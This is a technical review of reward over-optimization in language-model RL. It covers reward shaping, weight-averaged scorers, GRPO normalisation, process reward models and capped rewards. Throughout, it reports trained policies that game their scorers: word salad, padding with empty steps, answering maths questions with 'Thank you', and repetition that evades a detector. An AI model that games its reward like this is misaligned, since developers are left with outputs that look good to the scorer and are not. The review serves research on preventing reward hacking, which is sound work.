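A target applies to the average score, whereas the log-sigmoid reduces the reward for each high-scoring answer. With a single score, among policies that reach a given average, the one closest to the reference policy π_ref is proportional to π_ref · exp(w · r), where w is the Lagrange multiplier. This is also the optimal policy under an ordinary KL penalty with β = 1/w. In theory, a target therefore automates the choice of β, but the policy still weights answers exponentially by score, including those with wildly inflated scores.

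*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the constrained method on a 7-billion-parameter chatbot, with learned scorers of 0.8 to 2.7 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter gold scorer. The proxy score stayed near its target, but the gold score kept changing, so the same proxy score could correspond to different levels of quality. The adjustable weights also made training less stable.

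Their other measurements suggest why the proxy score was a poor guide. The proxy scorer agreed with the gold scorer on 76% of comparisons between answers made up entirely of tokens that were plausible under the proxy scorer's training data, but on only 58% of comparisons between answers that contained implausible tokens. Implausible tokens also became more common as training went on. Dai and colleagues therefore trained the policy to treat such tokens as having the lowest possible value. With this change, the gold score rose along with the proxy score for all three sizes of scorer.

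## A direct comparison of clipping, rescaling and sigmoid rewards

Wang and colleagues, who proposed the log-sigmoid, compared it mainly with the raw score, so their results don't show how it compares with a cap, a simple rescaling or a better scorer. Fu and colleagues trained the same chatbot with PPO under nine rewards. After one pass through the training prompts, the policy trained on a sigmoid of the centred score had a 71% win rate against the starting model, while the policy trained on the raw score had 0.1%. But all nine policies reached about 70% at some point in training, so the rewards differed mainly in how long the policy kept that win rate.

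### The experiment

Fu and colleagues used the Gemma2-2B language model and UltraFeedback-Binarized, a public collection of ranked chatbot answers. They kept about 33,000 examples in which the prompt and both answers were shorter than 512 tokens. They first trained the model for two epochs (passes through the data) to imitate the preferred answers. They trained a reward model from the same base model, and it ranked about 70% of held-out pairs correctly. They then ran PPO for one epoch with a KL coefficient of 0.005. In every run, they penalized the scores of overlong answers before applying any other transform.

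DeepSeek-V3, a large open language model, judged the answers. The main figures come from AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 open-ended prompts that adjusts the win rate for answer length. Win rates are measured against the model before PPO, which scores 50% by definition.

In the table, r is the proxy score, μ and s are the running mean and standard deviation of the scores during training, and r₈₅ is the estimated 85th percentile of the reference policy's scores for the same prompt. Three of the methods, ODIN, WARM and "Reg", change the scorer instead of shaping its score. ODIN is designed to separate quality from length, WARM averages several scorers, and "Reg" adds a regularisation term to the scorer's training loss.

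| Method | Reward | Win rate after one epoch (%) | Win rate of best checkpoint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unshaped | r | 0.10 | 70.48 |
| Clip | r, limited to μ ± s | 0.00 | 70.55 |
| Mean-and-deviation scaling | (r − μ) / s | 0.03 | 69.88 |
| Reg | r from a regularised scorer | 0.00 | 69.44 |
| ODIN | r from the quality head | 0.00 | 68.96 |
| Log-sigmoid | log σ(r − r₈₅) | 47.56 | 72.24 |
| WARM | r from an averaged scorer | 60.67 | 70.03 |
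| Min-max | (r − lowest r) / (highest r − lowest r) | 66.98 | 68.95 |
| Preference as Reward | average of σ(r − r_ref) over 10 reference answers | 70.81 | 69.43 |

A checkpoint is a copy of the policy saved during training. Fu and colleagues chose the best checkpoint by its win rate on a separate test set, which is how Preference as Reward could score slightly higher at the end of training than at its "best" checkpoint.

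With 805 prompts, a win rate near 70% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the best checkpoints are hard to tell apart, and Preference as Reward's lead over min-max after one epoch is suggestive at most. Five of the nine policies' win rates fell to almost zero, a drop far too large to be chance. Their answers also became much longer. ODIN's answers averaged four times the length of the starting model's, even though its scorer was designed to ignore length.

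The unshaped policy passed through 70% on its way down, so a developer who measured true quality often enough could have stopped training there and lost nothing. Fu and colleagues therefore describe the benefit of Preference as Reward as a wider window for early stopping. In a longer, two-epoch test, Preference as Reward kept its high win rate while min-max and WARM got worse.

The method needs very little extra computation. One reference answer per prompt worked about as well as ten. The sigmoid did much worse with no reference answer, as Wang and colleagues had found for the log-sigmoid.

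### Fixed ceilings and moving ones

In separate runs, Fu and colleagues capped the score at a fixed ceiling, which reduced exploitation. In the unshaped run, exploitation began when the proxy score reached about 6. The clip, mean-and-deviation and log-sigmoid runs failed at a similar score, while the min-max and Preference as Reward runs never exceeded that score. A fixed ceiling below 6 removes the incentive to enter the range where this scorer is unreliable.

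The clip in the table also has a ceiling, one standard deviation above the running mean, yet its policy ended with a win rate of zero. Judging from the formula, this may be because the ceiling depends on the policy's own scores and rises with them, though the experiment did not isolate this effect.

Suppose that a good answer scores 3, an answer made of word salad scores 8, and the standard deviation stays at 2.

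| Running mean | Band | Reward for the good answer | Reward for the word salad | Gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 to 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 to 5 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 to 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

At first, the clip removes all incentive to write word salad. But the policy still gains by improving its weaker answers towards 3, which raises the mean and therefore the ceiling. By the time the mean is 6, the gain from switching to word salad is 4, compared with 5 for the unshaped score. A fixed ceiling of 3 would have kept that gain at zero throughout.

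The band would stop rising if every answer earned the same score, because the standard deviation would then be zero. That is unlikely when typical scores differ between prompts. If the running mean covers the whole run, the ceiling lags behind the policy's scores but catches up as newer, higher scores accumulate.

Mean-and-deviation scaling has no ceiling, so its failure is less surprising. Preference as Reward has a limit that doesn't change as the trained policy moves, because the reference answers it scores come from the frozen reference policy. It also sets a separate limit for each prompt, which a single fixed ceiling can't do.

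### One KL coefficient for nine rewards

The success of min-max scaling is harder to explain, because it did almost as well as the sigmoid even though it only shifts and stretches the score. A stronger KL penalty may account for much of this, since shrinking the scores has the same effect on the best policy as raising the KL coefficient. If scores in the run ranged from −2 to 8, min-max scaling would turn a coefficient of 0.005 into an effective 0.05, while dividing by a standard deviation of 2 would raise it only to 0.01.

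The sigmoid also shrinks rewards. Its slope is never more than a quarter, so the penalty is at least four times as strong relative to the reward as it is with the raw score. Fu and colleagues used the same coefficient for all nine rewards, so they varied the relative strength of the penalty along with the shape of the reward. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by training with several coefficients and comparing policies at the same KL divergence.

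The shape of the reward function probably still matters. Min-max scaling failed during the second epoch, and because it is linear, the reward keeps rising with every increase in score. But these runs can't show how much of the sigmoid's advantage an unshaped reward with a well-chosen penalty would have matched.

### Why the log-sigmoid did worse than in its authors' tests

Wang and colleagues found that the log-sigmoid beat the raw score at every KL divergence they tested. Fu and colleagues also found that it beat the raw score by a wide margin after one epoch, but it finished slightly below the starting model.

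It learned well at first. Its best checkpoint had the highest win rate of the nine, 72.24%, so the fall came later in training. The final policy was still far from total collapse. On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that the judge scores out of 10, it scored 4.82, compared with 4.56 for the starting model, 1.93 for the unshaped policy and 5.06 for Preference as Reward.

The cause of the later fall is uncertain, but the KL coefficient is a strong candidate. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues used the log-sigmoid with a KL coefficient of at least about 0.02, four times Fu and colleagues' 0.005. The log-sigmoid needs a stronger penalty than the sigmoid because it stays steep for longer. Fu and colleagues set the reference level at the 85th percentile, so most of the starting policy's answers fell on the steep part of the curve.

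Suppose a typical reference answer scores 0, a good answer scores 2, which is also the 85th percentile, and word salad scores 7. Switching from the good answer to the word salad adds 0.12 to the sigmoid reward but 0.69 to the log-sigmoid reward. To discourage the switch equally, the log-sigmoid reward would need a KL coefficient of about 0.03, which is within the range that Wang and colleagues tested.

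A second possibility is the missing floor, which allows extremely negative rewards that are hard for PPO's critic to predict.

Fu and colleagues' reference levels may also have been less accurate, because their default was to use ten answers to each prompt, whereas Wang and colleagues used 64. If scores follow a bell curve, an 85th percentile estimated from ten answers is typically wrong by about 0.4 standard deviations, compared with about 0.16 for 64.

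Longer training doesn't explain the difference. Wang and colleagues trained for 20,000 steps with batches of 32, which would come to 640,000 answers, while one epoch for Fu and colleagues covered about 33,000 prompts. A weaker scorer also seems an unlikely explanation, since Wang and colleagues' had only 220 million parameters. The two studies also used different policies, preference data and judges. The simplest way to test the first explanation would be to run the log-sigmoid with several KL coefficients in Fu and colleagues' setup.

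### Averaging the weights of several scorers

Of the methods that changed the scorer, only WARM still had a policy better than the starting model after one epoch. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes several reward models from the same pretrained language model, varying the learning rate, data order and other settings, then averages their weights to make a single scorer. Averaging the weights of separately trained networks usually fails, but it works here because the shared pretraining keeps the weights similar. The result takes no more compute to run than one scorer, whereas averaging the predictions of ten scorers means running all ten.

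Their explanation for the benefit uses a simplified model in which each scorer learns only some features of the answers. If a fraction p of the scorers learn a feature, averaging their predictions gives it influence proportional to p, while averaging their weights gives it influence proportional to p². If 90% of scorers learn a useful feature and 20% learn an accidental one, averaging predictions gives the useful feature 4.5 times as much influence as the accidental one, and averaging weights gives it about 20 times as much.

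Ramé and colleagues tested this by reversing 25% of the training labels. The weight-averaged scorer memorised fewer of the false labels than the ensemble that averaged predictions, and was more accurate on summaries from new policies. Like averaging predictions, though, averaging weights does not remove a bias that every scorer learns.

The policies in the main experiment learned to summarise Reddit posts, with rewards from small scorers in Google's PaLM family and a larger PaLM model as the judge. The policy trained on the average of several scorers won 79.4% of comparisons with a policy trained on a single scorer. Averaging also delayed the decline in quality, as measured by a separate control scorer. Averaging ten scorers delayed it further than averaging six but didn't raise peak quality, possibly because the four additional scorers were less accurate. The judge had also labelled the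 training preferences, so it couldn't expose errors in those labels.

Fu and colleagues averaged five scorers trained with different learning rates and random seeds. The policy's win rate reached 61% after one epoch and fell in the second, which fits the pattern of averaging delaying exploitation. WARM does not cap the score, so a policy that trains for long enough can still exploit the remaining errors. Developers could also apply a sigmoid to the averaged scorer's output, and Wang and colleagues consider the two approaches complementary.

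### The critic

Fu and colleagues' main explanation for the benefits of bounded rewards concerns the critic, the network that PPO trains to predict future reward. At each token, the critic reads the answer so far and predicts the total reward still to come. PPO then calculates

δ_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

where r_t is the reward at that token, V is the critic's prediction and s_t is the text so far. A positive δ means that things turned out better than the critic expected, so PPO makes the token more likely. The scorer's reward arrives only at the last token, so for all the earlier ones δ depends almost entirely on the critic.

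If raw scores keep rising during training, the critic has to predict a moving target. A critic that has learned to expect a score of 3 will be wrong by 5 when the policy starts producing answers that score 8. These errors feed into the policy's updates and may push the policy in bad directions. A sigmoid keeps the final reward between 0 and 1, so a critic that predicts within this range can't be wrong by more than 1. Fu and colleagues found that the critic's loss was lower and steadier when rewards were bounded.

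The two theorems supporting the explanation are weaker than they may appear. The first bounds the variance of the total future reward by 1/(1 − γ)² when every reward is between −1 and 1, where γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. But the PPO runs used a γ of 1, which makes this bound infinite. The scorer's reward still has bounded variance, because it comes only once and always lies between 0 and 1, which limits its variance to 1/4. But the same limit applies to min-max scaling and any other reward confined to that range.

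The second theorem compares the sigmoid with a random reward that has the same average. The random reward simulates one rater's vote between the new answer and the reference. It is 1 if the rater prefers the new answer, which happens with probability σ(r − r_ref), and 0 otherwise. Using the probability itself as the reward makes the policy's updates less noisy. That is a good reason to use the probability instead of a simulated vote, but it doesn't show that the sigmoid is better than another smooth curve or a fixed ceiling.

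The experiments with other algorithms partly support the critic account. An unstable critic can make exploitation worse, but exploitation can also occur without a critic. Preference as Reward helped most in algorithms with a critic when the critic's predictions became unstable. GRPO has no critic, and Gemma2-2B showed no exploitation when Fu and colleagues trained it with GRPO. But exploitation appeared under GRPO with Llama3.1-8B, and mildly with Gemma2-9B. Gao and colleagues had also found that true quality can fall in best-of-n sampling, which uses no critic and doesn't train the policy.

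### When predicted preference stops tracking quality

Fu and colleagues also measured where the scorer becomes unreliable. For each shaping method, they compared the scorer's predicted preference for the new answer, σ(r − r_ref), with the policy's win rate as judged by DeepSeek-V3. The two rose together until the predicted preference reached about 0.8, and above that level the win rate fell.

A predicted preference of 0.8 corresponds to a lead of only 1.4 points over the reference answer. The sigmoid is still fairly steep there, with 64% of its maximum slope, but the reward can rise by at most another 0.2, however large the raw score becomes. The sigmoid does not flatten exactly where the scorer stops being informative, so its success probably depends partly on the KL penalty, which matters more as the slope declines.

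A ceiling at a lead of 1.4 points would match the measurement more closely. But the 0.8 figure comes from one family of experiments, with a scorer that gets 70% of pairs right. A better scorer might remain informative for longer, so a developer using one would have to measure the limit again. For the methods that modified the scorer, the predicted preference was a poor guide to the win rate throughout.

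### Other models and algorithms

The full nine-way comparison used one small model. Fu and colleagues repeated it with Anthropic's helpfulness data, and Preference as Reward again kept a high win rate throughout the epoch. They also compared Preference as Reward with the unshaped score on four base models and with four algorithms: PPO, GRPO, DPO and A2C (an older method that, like PPO, uses a critic).

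Preference as Reward didn't help in every setting. On Qwen3-4B it did no better than the raw score, and its effect was weaker under GRPO than under PPO. DPO was often as good as reinforcement learning with the shaped reward. A developer who already gets stable results from one of these methods may therefore have little to gain.

The evidence about true quality also comes almost entirely from one language model's judgements. Fu and colleagues checked these against human judgements on 200 examples, but the human raters were two of the paper's authors. The model is unlikely to confuse a normal answer with a paragraph about celestial gardens, but its judgements are less reliable for ranking methods whose win rates are within a few points of each other.

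### How GRPO restores the differences that shaping removes

One possible explanation for the weaker effect is that GRPO standardises rewards. Suppose GRPO samples two answers to each prompt and the reward is the sigmoid of the centred score. Prompt A's answers have centred scores of −1 and 1. Prompt B's answers are far above the reference, with centred scores of 5 and 8, which the sigmoid turns into 0.9933 and 0.9997.

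| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Centred scores | −1 and 1 | 5 and 8 |
| Sigmoid rewards | 0.27 and 0.73 | 0.9933 and 0.9997 |
| Sigmoid rewards minus their mean | −0.23 and 0.23 | −0.003 and 0.003 |
| After dividing by the standard deviation | −1 and 1 | −1 and 1 |

Without the division, prompt B would hardly affect the policy, because the rewards for prompt A are about 73 times as far apart as those for prompt B. With it, both prompts have equal influence, and starting from the raw scores would have given the same values. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that in any group of two, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards.

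The KL penalty doesn't make up for this. In Fu and colleagues' PPO runs, the penalty is part of the reward. The sigmoid's gain of 0.006 for moving from a score of 5 to a score of 8 would offset the penalty on only about 1.3 nats of extra KL divergence, so it does little to push the policy toward a large change. In their GRPO runs, the penalty is added after the division has already turned the gain of 0.006 into a gain of 2.

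In larger groups, dividing by the standard deviation restores the spread of the rewards but not the relative gaps between the raw scores. Suppose five answers have centred scores of −1, 0, 1, 2 and 7, and the answer scoring 7 is an exploit. After standardisation, the exploit leads the next-best answer by 1.8 standard deviations with raw scores but by only 0.45 with the sigmoid. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) draws the same distinction. If rewards can only be 0 or 1, standardisation completely cancels any prompt-wide scaling. If the rewards are continuous and have been transformed, standardisation generally changes their values but does not undo the transformation.

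Shaping should therefore help most under GRPO while exploits are rare, because a typical group still contains ordinary answers. Once the rewards for nearly all the answers to a prompt are saturated, dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies the small differences that remain. This is an inference from the formula, but it fits Fu and colleagues' finding that the sigmoid helped less under GRPO than under PPO.

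The same amplification can cause problems without any shaping. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) observes that scorers often give nearly identical scores to similar images of the same prompt. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so if that falls from 0.1 to 0.01, a given difference in score has ten times the effect on the update. The paper calls the result an illusory advantage and argues that it drives policies to exploit small biases in the scorer.

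Their remedy is to compare the images in each group in pairs and use each image's win rate as its reward. This removes the effect of tiny differences in score, but tiny differences in quality can still produce large differences in reward. If the judge ranks five almost identical images consistently, their win rates are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the same as for five very different images.

A more direct remedy is to subtract the group's mean and skip the division. In the two-prompt example, prompt B would then keep its small influence. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies skipping the division as the key difference between GRPO and its variant Dr. GRPO. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved results when the rewards came from a noisy learned scorer. The change made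 little difference on maths problems, where exact right-or-wrong rewards left no scoring noise to magnify.

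## Maths solvers that repeat steps to collect reward

A single right-or-wrong reward at the end of a long maths solution gives little information about which steps helped. Developers can add a process reward model, which scores every step. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that training a small maths solver on these scores plus the reward for correct answers left it much worse than before training. It had learned to write more and more steps, many of them empty.

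### Paying for every step

Gao, Xu and colleagues used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open language model, on maths questions with known answers. A correct final answer earned 5 points. Each step also earned a score of at most 1 from the process reward model, so five or six well-rated steps were worth about as much as a correct answer.

The scorer learned from automatic labels. For each step in a sample solution, a larger model wrote eight continuations from that point, and the step counted as correct if any of them reached the right answer. An empty step can easily pass this test because it does no damage to the solution so far. The labels therefore didn't distinguish steps that made progress from steps that merely did no harm.

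In one example, the trained policy had to find the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. It began with "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.98 and 0.97 although they contained no mathematics. Later steps shrank to single words, and one was just an emoji. The solution earned a return of 146.42, whereas a correct five-step solution could earn at most 10.

The scorer rated the emptiest steps lower, giving 0.20 to the emoji and 0.13 to a step consisting of the word "nothing". But these scores were still positive, so every extra step added to the total.

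### Clip and Delta

Gao, Xu and colleagues proposed two ways to stop the total from growing with the number of steps. Write r_k for the score of step k in a solution with K steps. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score and removes anything above zero:

Clip: min(r_k − η, 0)

A good step earns nothing, and a poor one loses reward. Delta instead pays the difference between each step's score and the next one's:

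Delta: r_k − r_(k+1) for steps before K − 1, r_(K−1) for step K − 1, and 0 for the last step

The last step needs no score because the answer checker already covers it. When the two methods are combined, Clip comes first.

The table applies them to an invented four-step solution in which the policy has written step 2 three times. The threshold is 0.85.

| Step | Raw score | Clip | Delta | Clip, then Delta |
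|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, repeated | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, repeated again | 0.80 | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Answer | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total with repeats | 5.20 | −0.15 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Total without repeats | 3.60 | −0.05 | 0.90 | 0 |

The repeats add 1.60 to the raw total. Under Clip they lower the total by 0.10, and under Delta they make no difference, because every score after the first is added once and subtracted once. With a threshold below 0.80, the repeats would also have had no effect under Clip. But if the threshold is too high, even sound steps lose reward, and the policy gains by writing fewer of them.

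Two older remedies did worse on solutions that the team had deliberately padded. With a fixed penalty per step, padding that scored well still raised the total reward. Dividing the total by the number of steps failed when the padding repeated the final sentence. In the example, four extra copies of the answer would raise the average score from 0.90 to 0.95.

### A small gain over the answer checker

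The next table gives accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next token, while sampling draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities.

| Reward | Greedy (%) | Sampled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Correctness alone | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Correctness + whole-solution scorer | 30.57 | 27.12 |
| Correctness + raw step scores | 11.16 | 14.68 |
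| Correctness + standardised step scores | 29.66 | 27.14 |
| Correctness + Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| Correctness + Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| Correctness + Clip and Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

The figures for raw scores come from the end of the first epoch, because the policy's performance declined afterwards. The figures for standardised scores come from the second epoch, and by the fifth, greedy accuracy had fallen to 12.36%. The scorer that rated whole solutions made no difference, probably because it only estimated what the answer checker already determined.

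Clip and Delta prevented the collapse, but the best result was only 0.86 points (43 of the 5,000 test problems) above training with no learned scorer. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.65 points from the choice of problems alone, so the difference could easily be chance. Sampling eight solutions to each question instead of one was a simpler change and had a larger effect, raising greedy accuracy from 29.12% to 30.58% when the team trained on correctness alone.

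Across six Qwen models, adding the clipped and differenced scores changed greedy accuracy by between −0.42 and +0.86 points, with an average gain of 0.36. Sampled accuracy improved for all six, by an average of 1.24 points. The chance that at least one of 16 sampled solutions was right hardly changed. The step scores therefore seem to have made the policies slightly more reliable on problems they could already solve, but not to have helped them solve many new ones. These gains are small for a developer who already has an answer checker and would have to train and run a second model to get them.

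### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Rewards for progress can backfire even without a learned scorer. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a simulated bicycle that learned to ride in circles. It received a reward for moving towards its goal and no penalty for moving away, so each lap added to its total reward.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives each state a number, called its potential and written Φ. For a maths solver, the state is the question plus the steps written so far. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns a bonus of

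F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the usual discount on later rewards. Ng and colleagues proved that adding such a bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. They also proved that no other form of bonus can guarantee this without further assumptions about the task.

The proof is simplest when γ = 1. Summing the bonuses over a whole solution adds and subtracts each intermediate potential once, leaving the potential of the final state minus that of the first. If every final state has a potential of zero, the total bonus is −Φ(first state). The first state is the question, which the policy cannot change, so every solution to that question receives the same total bonus.

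Suppose the potential is the estimated chance of reaching the right answer. It starts at 0.3, rises to 0.6 after a useful step, stays at 0.6 after an empty one and reaches 0.9 after another useful step. It returns to zero when the solution ends. Each bonus is the change in potential, so the bonuses are 0.3, 0, 0.3 and −0.9. They add up to −0.3, and adding more empty steps would not change that total.

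*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that the guarantee holds even if the potential is inaccurate. An error in the scorer therefore can't make a bad policy the best one, though a poor potential can slow learning. A bonus that the agent can collect only once is less safe because, as *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes, it can still change which sequence of actions earns the most.

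The theorem also does not establish whether training will find the best policy. *TACO* (2026) rewards tool use with potential differences, where the potential is the correctness of a trial answer. The paper treats the theorem as support for this design rather than a guarantee, because GRPO normalises rewards within each group and the trial answer only approximates the chance of success.

### Where Delta departs from the theorem

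If the potential is minus the step's score and γ is 1, the bonus for moving from step k to step k + 1 is r_k − r_(k+1), which is Delta's formula. But Delta's sum starts at the first step instead of at the question, so its total is r_1, the first step's score. The policy writes that step, so it can still earn reward with an opening that the scorer overrates.

This incentive is limited, because no score exceeds 1 and a correct answer is worth 5. Raising the first step's score by 0.5 would be worth as much as raising the chance of a correct answer by 10 percentage points.

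Delta also assigns each difference one step too early, because the reward for step k depends on the score of step k + 1, which the policy has not yet written. PPO credits each step only with the rewards from that step onwards. Gao, Xu and colleagues show in an appendix that, under Delta, these rewards add up to the step's own score plus the reward for correctness.

Suppose the policy writes an empty step that scores 0.98 just before its final answer. The empty step lowers the previous step's reward by 0.98, so the solution's total does not change. But PPO treats the previous step's reward as fixed when it assigns credit to the empty step, so the empty step gets 0.98. Finishing immediately would have earned credit for correctness alone. Delta's formula therefore leaves some local incentive to pad, even though padding cannot raise the total.

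Applying Clip first removes this incentive, because no clipped score is above zero. This may be one reason the combination had the highest greedy accuracy, although Delta also trained stably by itself.

### Scoring a solution by its worst step

When developers use a process reward model to choose among finished solutions, they often judge each solution by its lowest step score, because one false step is enough to ruin a proof. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue that reinforcement learning should use the same rule. Their method, PURE, gives every step up to and including the worst one a return equal to the worst score, and gives later steps a return of zero.

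Suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.8, −0.6 and 0.4.

| Step | Score | Return, sum of remaining scores | Return under PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.5 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| 3 | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

With the ordinary sum, the first step earns 1.5 even though the solution goes wrong. Adding more well-rated steps at the start would increase that return but could never raise the minimum.

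In practice, PURE uses a smooth version of the minimum. It multiplies each score r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/T), with the weights adding up to one, and then sums the results as usual. Cheng and colleagues set T to 0.1, which gives the third step in this example more than 99.9% of the weight.

They trained three Qwen models on about 8,000 maths problems. Their process reward model had learned from human judgements of individual steps, so automatic labelling alone could not explain its mistakes. With the ordinary sum, training collapsed at step 25 for the 7-billion-parameter maths model. By step 80, its average accuracy on five benchmarks was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training. The policy learned to plan solutions without carrying them out, because planning steps had high scores and attempts at a solution risked low ones.

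With PURE, the same model reached 49.3% using the scorer alone and 48.3% using an answer checker alone. A mixture of the two, with known answers for only a tenth of the problems, reached 53.3%. Nearly all of that lead came from AMC23, which has only 40 problems. The mixture scored 82.5% on it, and the other two methods scored 60%. On the remaining four benchmarks, the averages were 45.4%, 45.3% and 46.0%. With the other two models, the mixture led by about 2.5 points even without AMC23, which is better evidence in its favor. All these results come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't include any later collapse.

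The scorer did make learning faster. On one benchmark, policies trained with it needed about 30% as many training steps to reach the accuracy of policies trained with the answer checker.

### Answers with no steps at all

PURE delayed exploitation but did not prevent it. When Cheng and colleagues used the scorer alone, the process reward rose sharply around training step 270 while correctness fell. The policy had started answering maths questions with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or an empty response.

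The scorer reads from left to right, so its score for a polite opening does not depend on whether a solution follows. Taking the minimum of the step scores does not fix this. If a response consists only of "Thank you." and that step scores 0.9, the minimum is 0.9, whereas a real solution with one doubtful step might have a minimum of 0.5. Taking the minimum therefore rewards the policy for leaving out any step that might score badly, while summing the scores rewards it for adding steps.

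Another version of the method produced solutions with a single enormous step, because the team had subtracted a baseline that penalised solutions with more steps. Changing the baseline fixed this. Having known answers for a tenth of the problems was enough to prevent the empty answers, because an empty answer never passes the checker.

In one run with known answers and doubled process rewards, the answer checker marked some long, highly repetitive solutions correct because they happened to end with the right answer, and training collapsed within five updates. When the team gave zero reward to repetitive solutions, the policy learned forms of repetition that their detector missed.

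*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a later review by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), concludes that process reward models are often better than whole-solution scorers at choosing among finished answers, but that their advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where they can suffer severe reward hacking. *SHAPE* (2026) reports a shift towards rules that estimate progress without a learned step scorer.

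### Paying for style only when the answer is correct

An agent can also earn more reward from good working habits than from right answers. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes an agent that searched for information to answer questions. Its reward was a weighted sum of correctness, support from evidence, efficient searching and correct formatting. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference fell from about 26.8% to 19.9%, while the training reward climbed to about 0.50. The agent was earning reward from the other components without finding the answer.

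Training collapsed at step 1,302 as answers became too long. Verma doubled the length limit, but training collapsed again at step 1,416. Adjusting the weights would not have solved the problem either, because any weighted sum lets the agent collect style points without being correct.

Verma's alternative multiplies the style points by a gate that depends on correctness. The measure of correctness is F1, which runs from 0 to 1 according to how many words the answer shares with the reference. The reward is

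F1 + F1 · σ(F1) · style,

where σ is the sigmoid. The gate, F1 · σ(F1), is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 for an exact match. Suppose good style is worth 0.6. Under the sum, a wrong but stylish answer earns 0.6 and beats a plain answer with an F1 of 0.5. With the gate, the wrong answer earns nothing, and a correct and stylish answer earns 1.44.

The gate prioritises correctness in a way that adding the rewards together cannot. But it also turns off penalties when the answer is wrong, so an agent that fails after 20 searches receives the same reward as one that fails after a single search. If almost every answer is wrong, the style rewards have almost no effect. In that case, Verma recommends training on worked examples first, or giving partial credit.

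There is only limited evidence that the gate itself made the difference. In a separate run without the gate, the agent avoided collapse but performed worse. Removing the style rewards entirely caused a collapse and a burst of pointless searches. Verma also warns that several evaluations of the search agent disagree, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

### A capped reward that agents still gamed

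Clip and Delta are based on the idea that an agent has no reason to farm a reward whose total is bounded. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested this idea in small grid worlds. In the main task, an agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Reaching the goal quickly earned almost 1 point.

Metoyer added a second reward modelled on needs such as hunger. The agent had three needs: to see new views, to pick up an object and to open a door. Each started at 0.5, grew over time and fell when the agent did the relevant thing. The agent's drive, D, was the sum of the squares of the three needs, and each step paid the reduction in drive:

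reward at step t = D_t − D_(t+1)

The rewards over an episode of T steps form a telescoping sum, in which the intermediate terms cancel to leave D_0 − D_T. The starting drive is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 and the drive can't fall below zero, so an agent can collect at most 0.75 in total. It can drop the key and pick it up again, but the reward for reducing the need only offsets what it lost while the need was growing. The limit also holds when later rewards are discounted.

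Metoyer then gave the agents an action that reset all three needs to zero. PPO agents solved the task in 71 of 80 runs without this action, but in only 2 of 80 with it. In a second task, the count fell from 20 out of 20 to none.

The cap worked as the formula predicts, and solving the task still earned more reward than not solving it. On each of 200 sampled layouts, Metoyer found a solution that used the reset once or twice, then went to the goal, for a total of at least 1.46 points. An agent that never reached the goal could earn at most 0.75. The trained agents earned about 0.7, less than half of what they could have earned by solving the task.

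The agents' policies had remained close to random. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only 14% to 17%. Metoyer suggests that the reset made aimless behaviour too rewarding. An agent choosing at random among its seven actions would press the reset about 91 times in 640 steps, which would keep its needs low and collect most of the available 0.75. The agent would then have little left to learn from the satisfaction signal, and rewards for resetting would far outnumber the rare rewards for reaching the goal. Metoyer has not tested this explanation directly.

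### Advantage normalisation and the price of a reset

Advantage normalisation may have contributed to the failure. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out than the critic predicted. PPO implementations often subtract the mean advantage in each small batch and divide by the standard deviation, much as GRPO does with rewards in a group. This amplifies a weak signal when the only reward is a rare success, but if frequent resets also produce rewards, those rewards affect the standard deviation too and can reduce the weight given to the success.

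In the experiments, agents given only the task reward solved the task in 11 of 20 runs with normalisation and in none without it. But normalisation also made farming possible when the needs grew quickly and there was no reset action. In 9 of 20 runs with normalisation, agents kept dropping the key and picking it up again, compared with none of 20 without it. The agents lost reward overall by doing this, so it was a failure of learning rather than a flaw in the cap.

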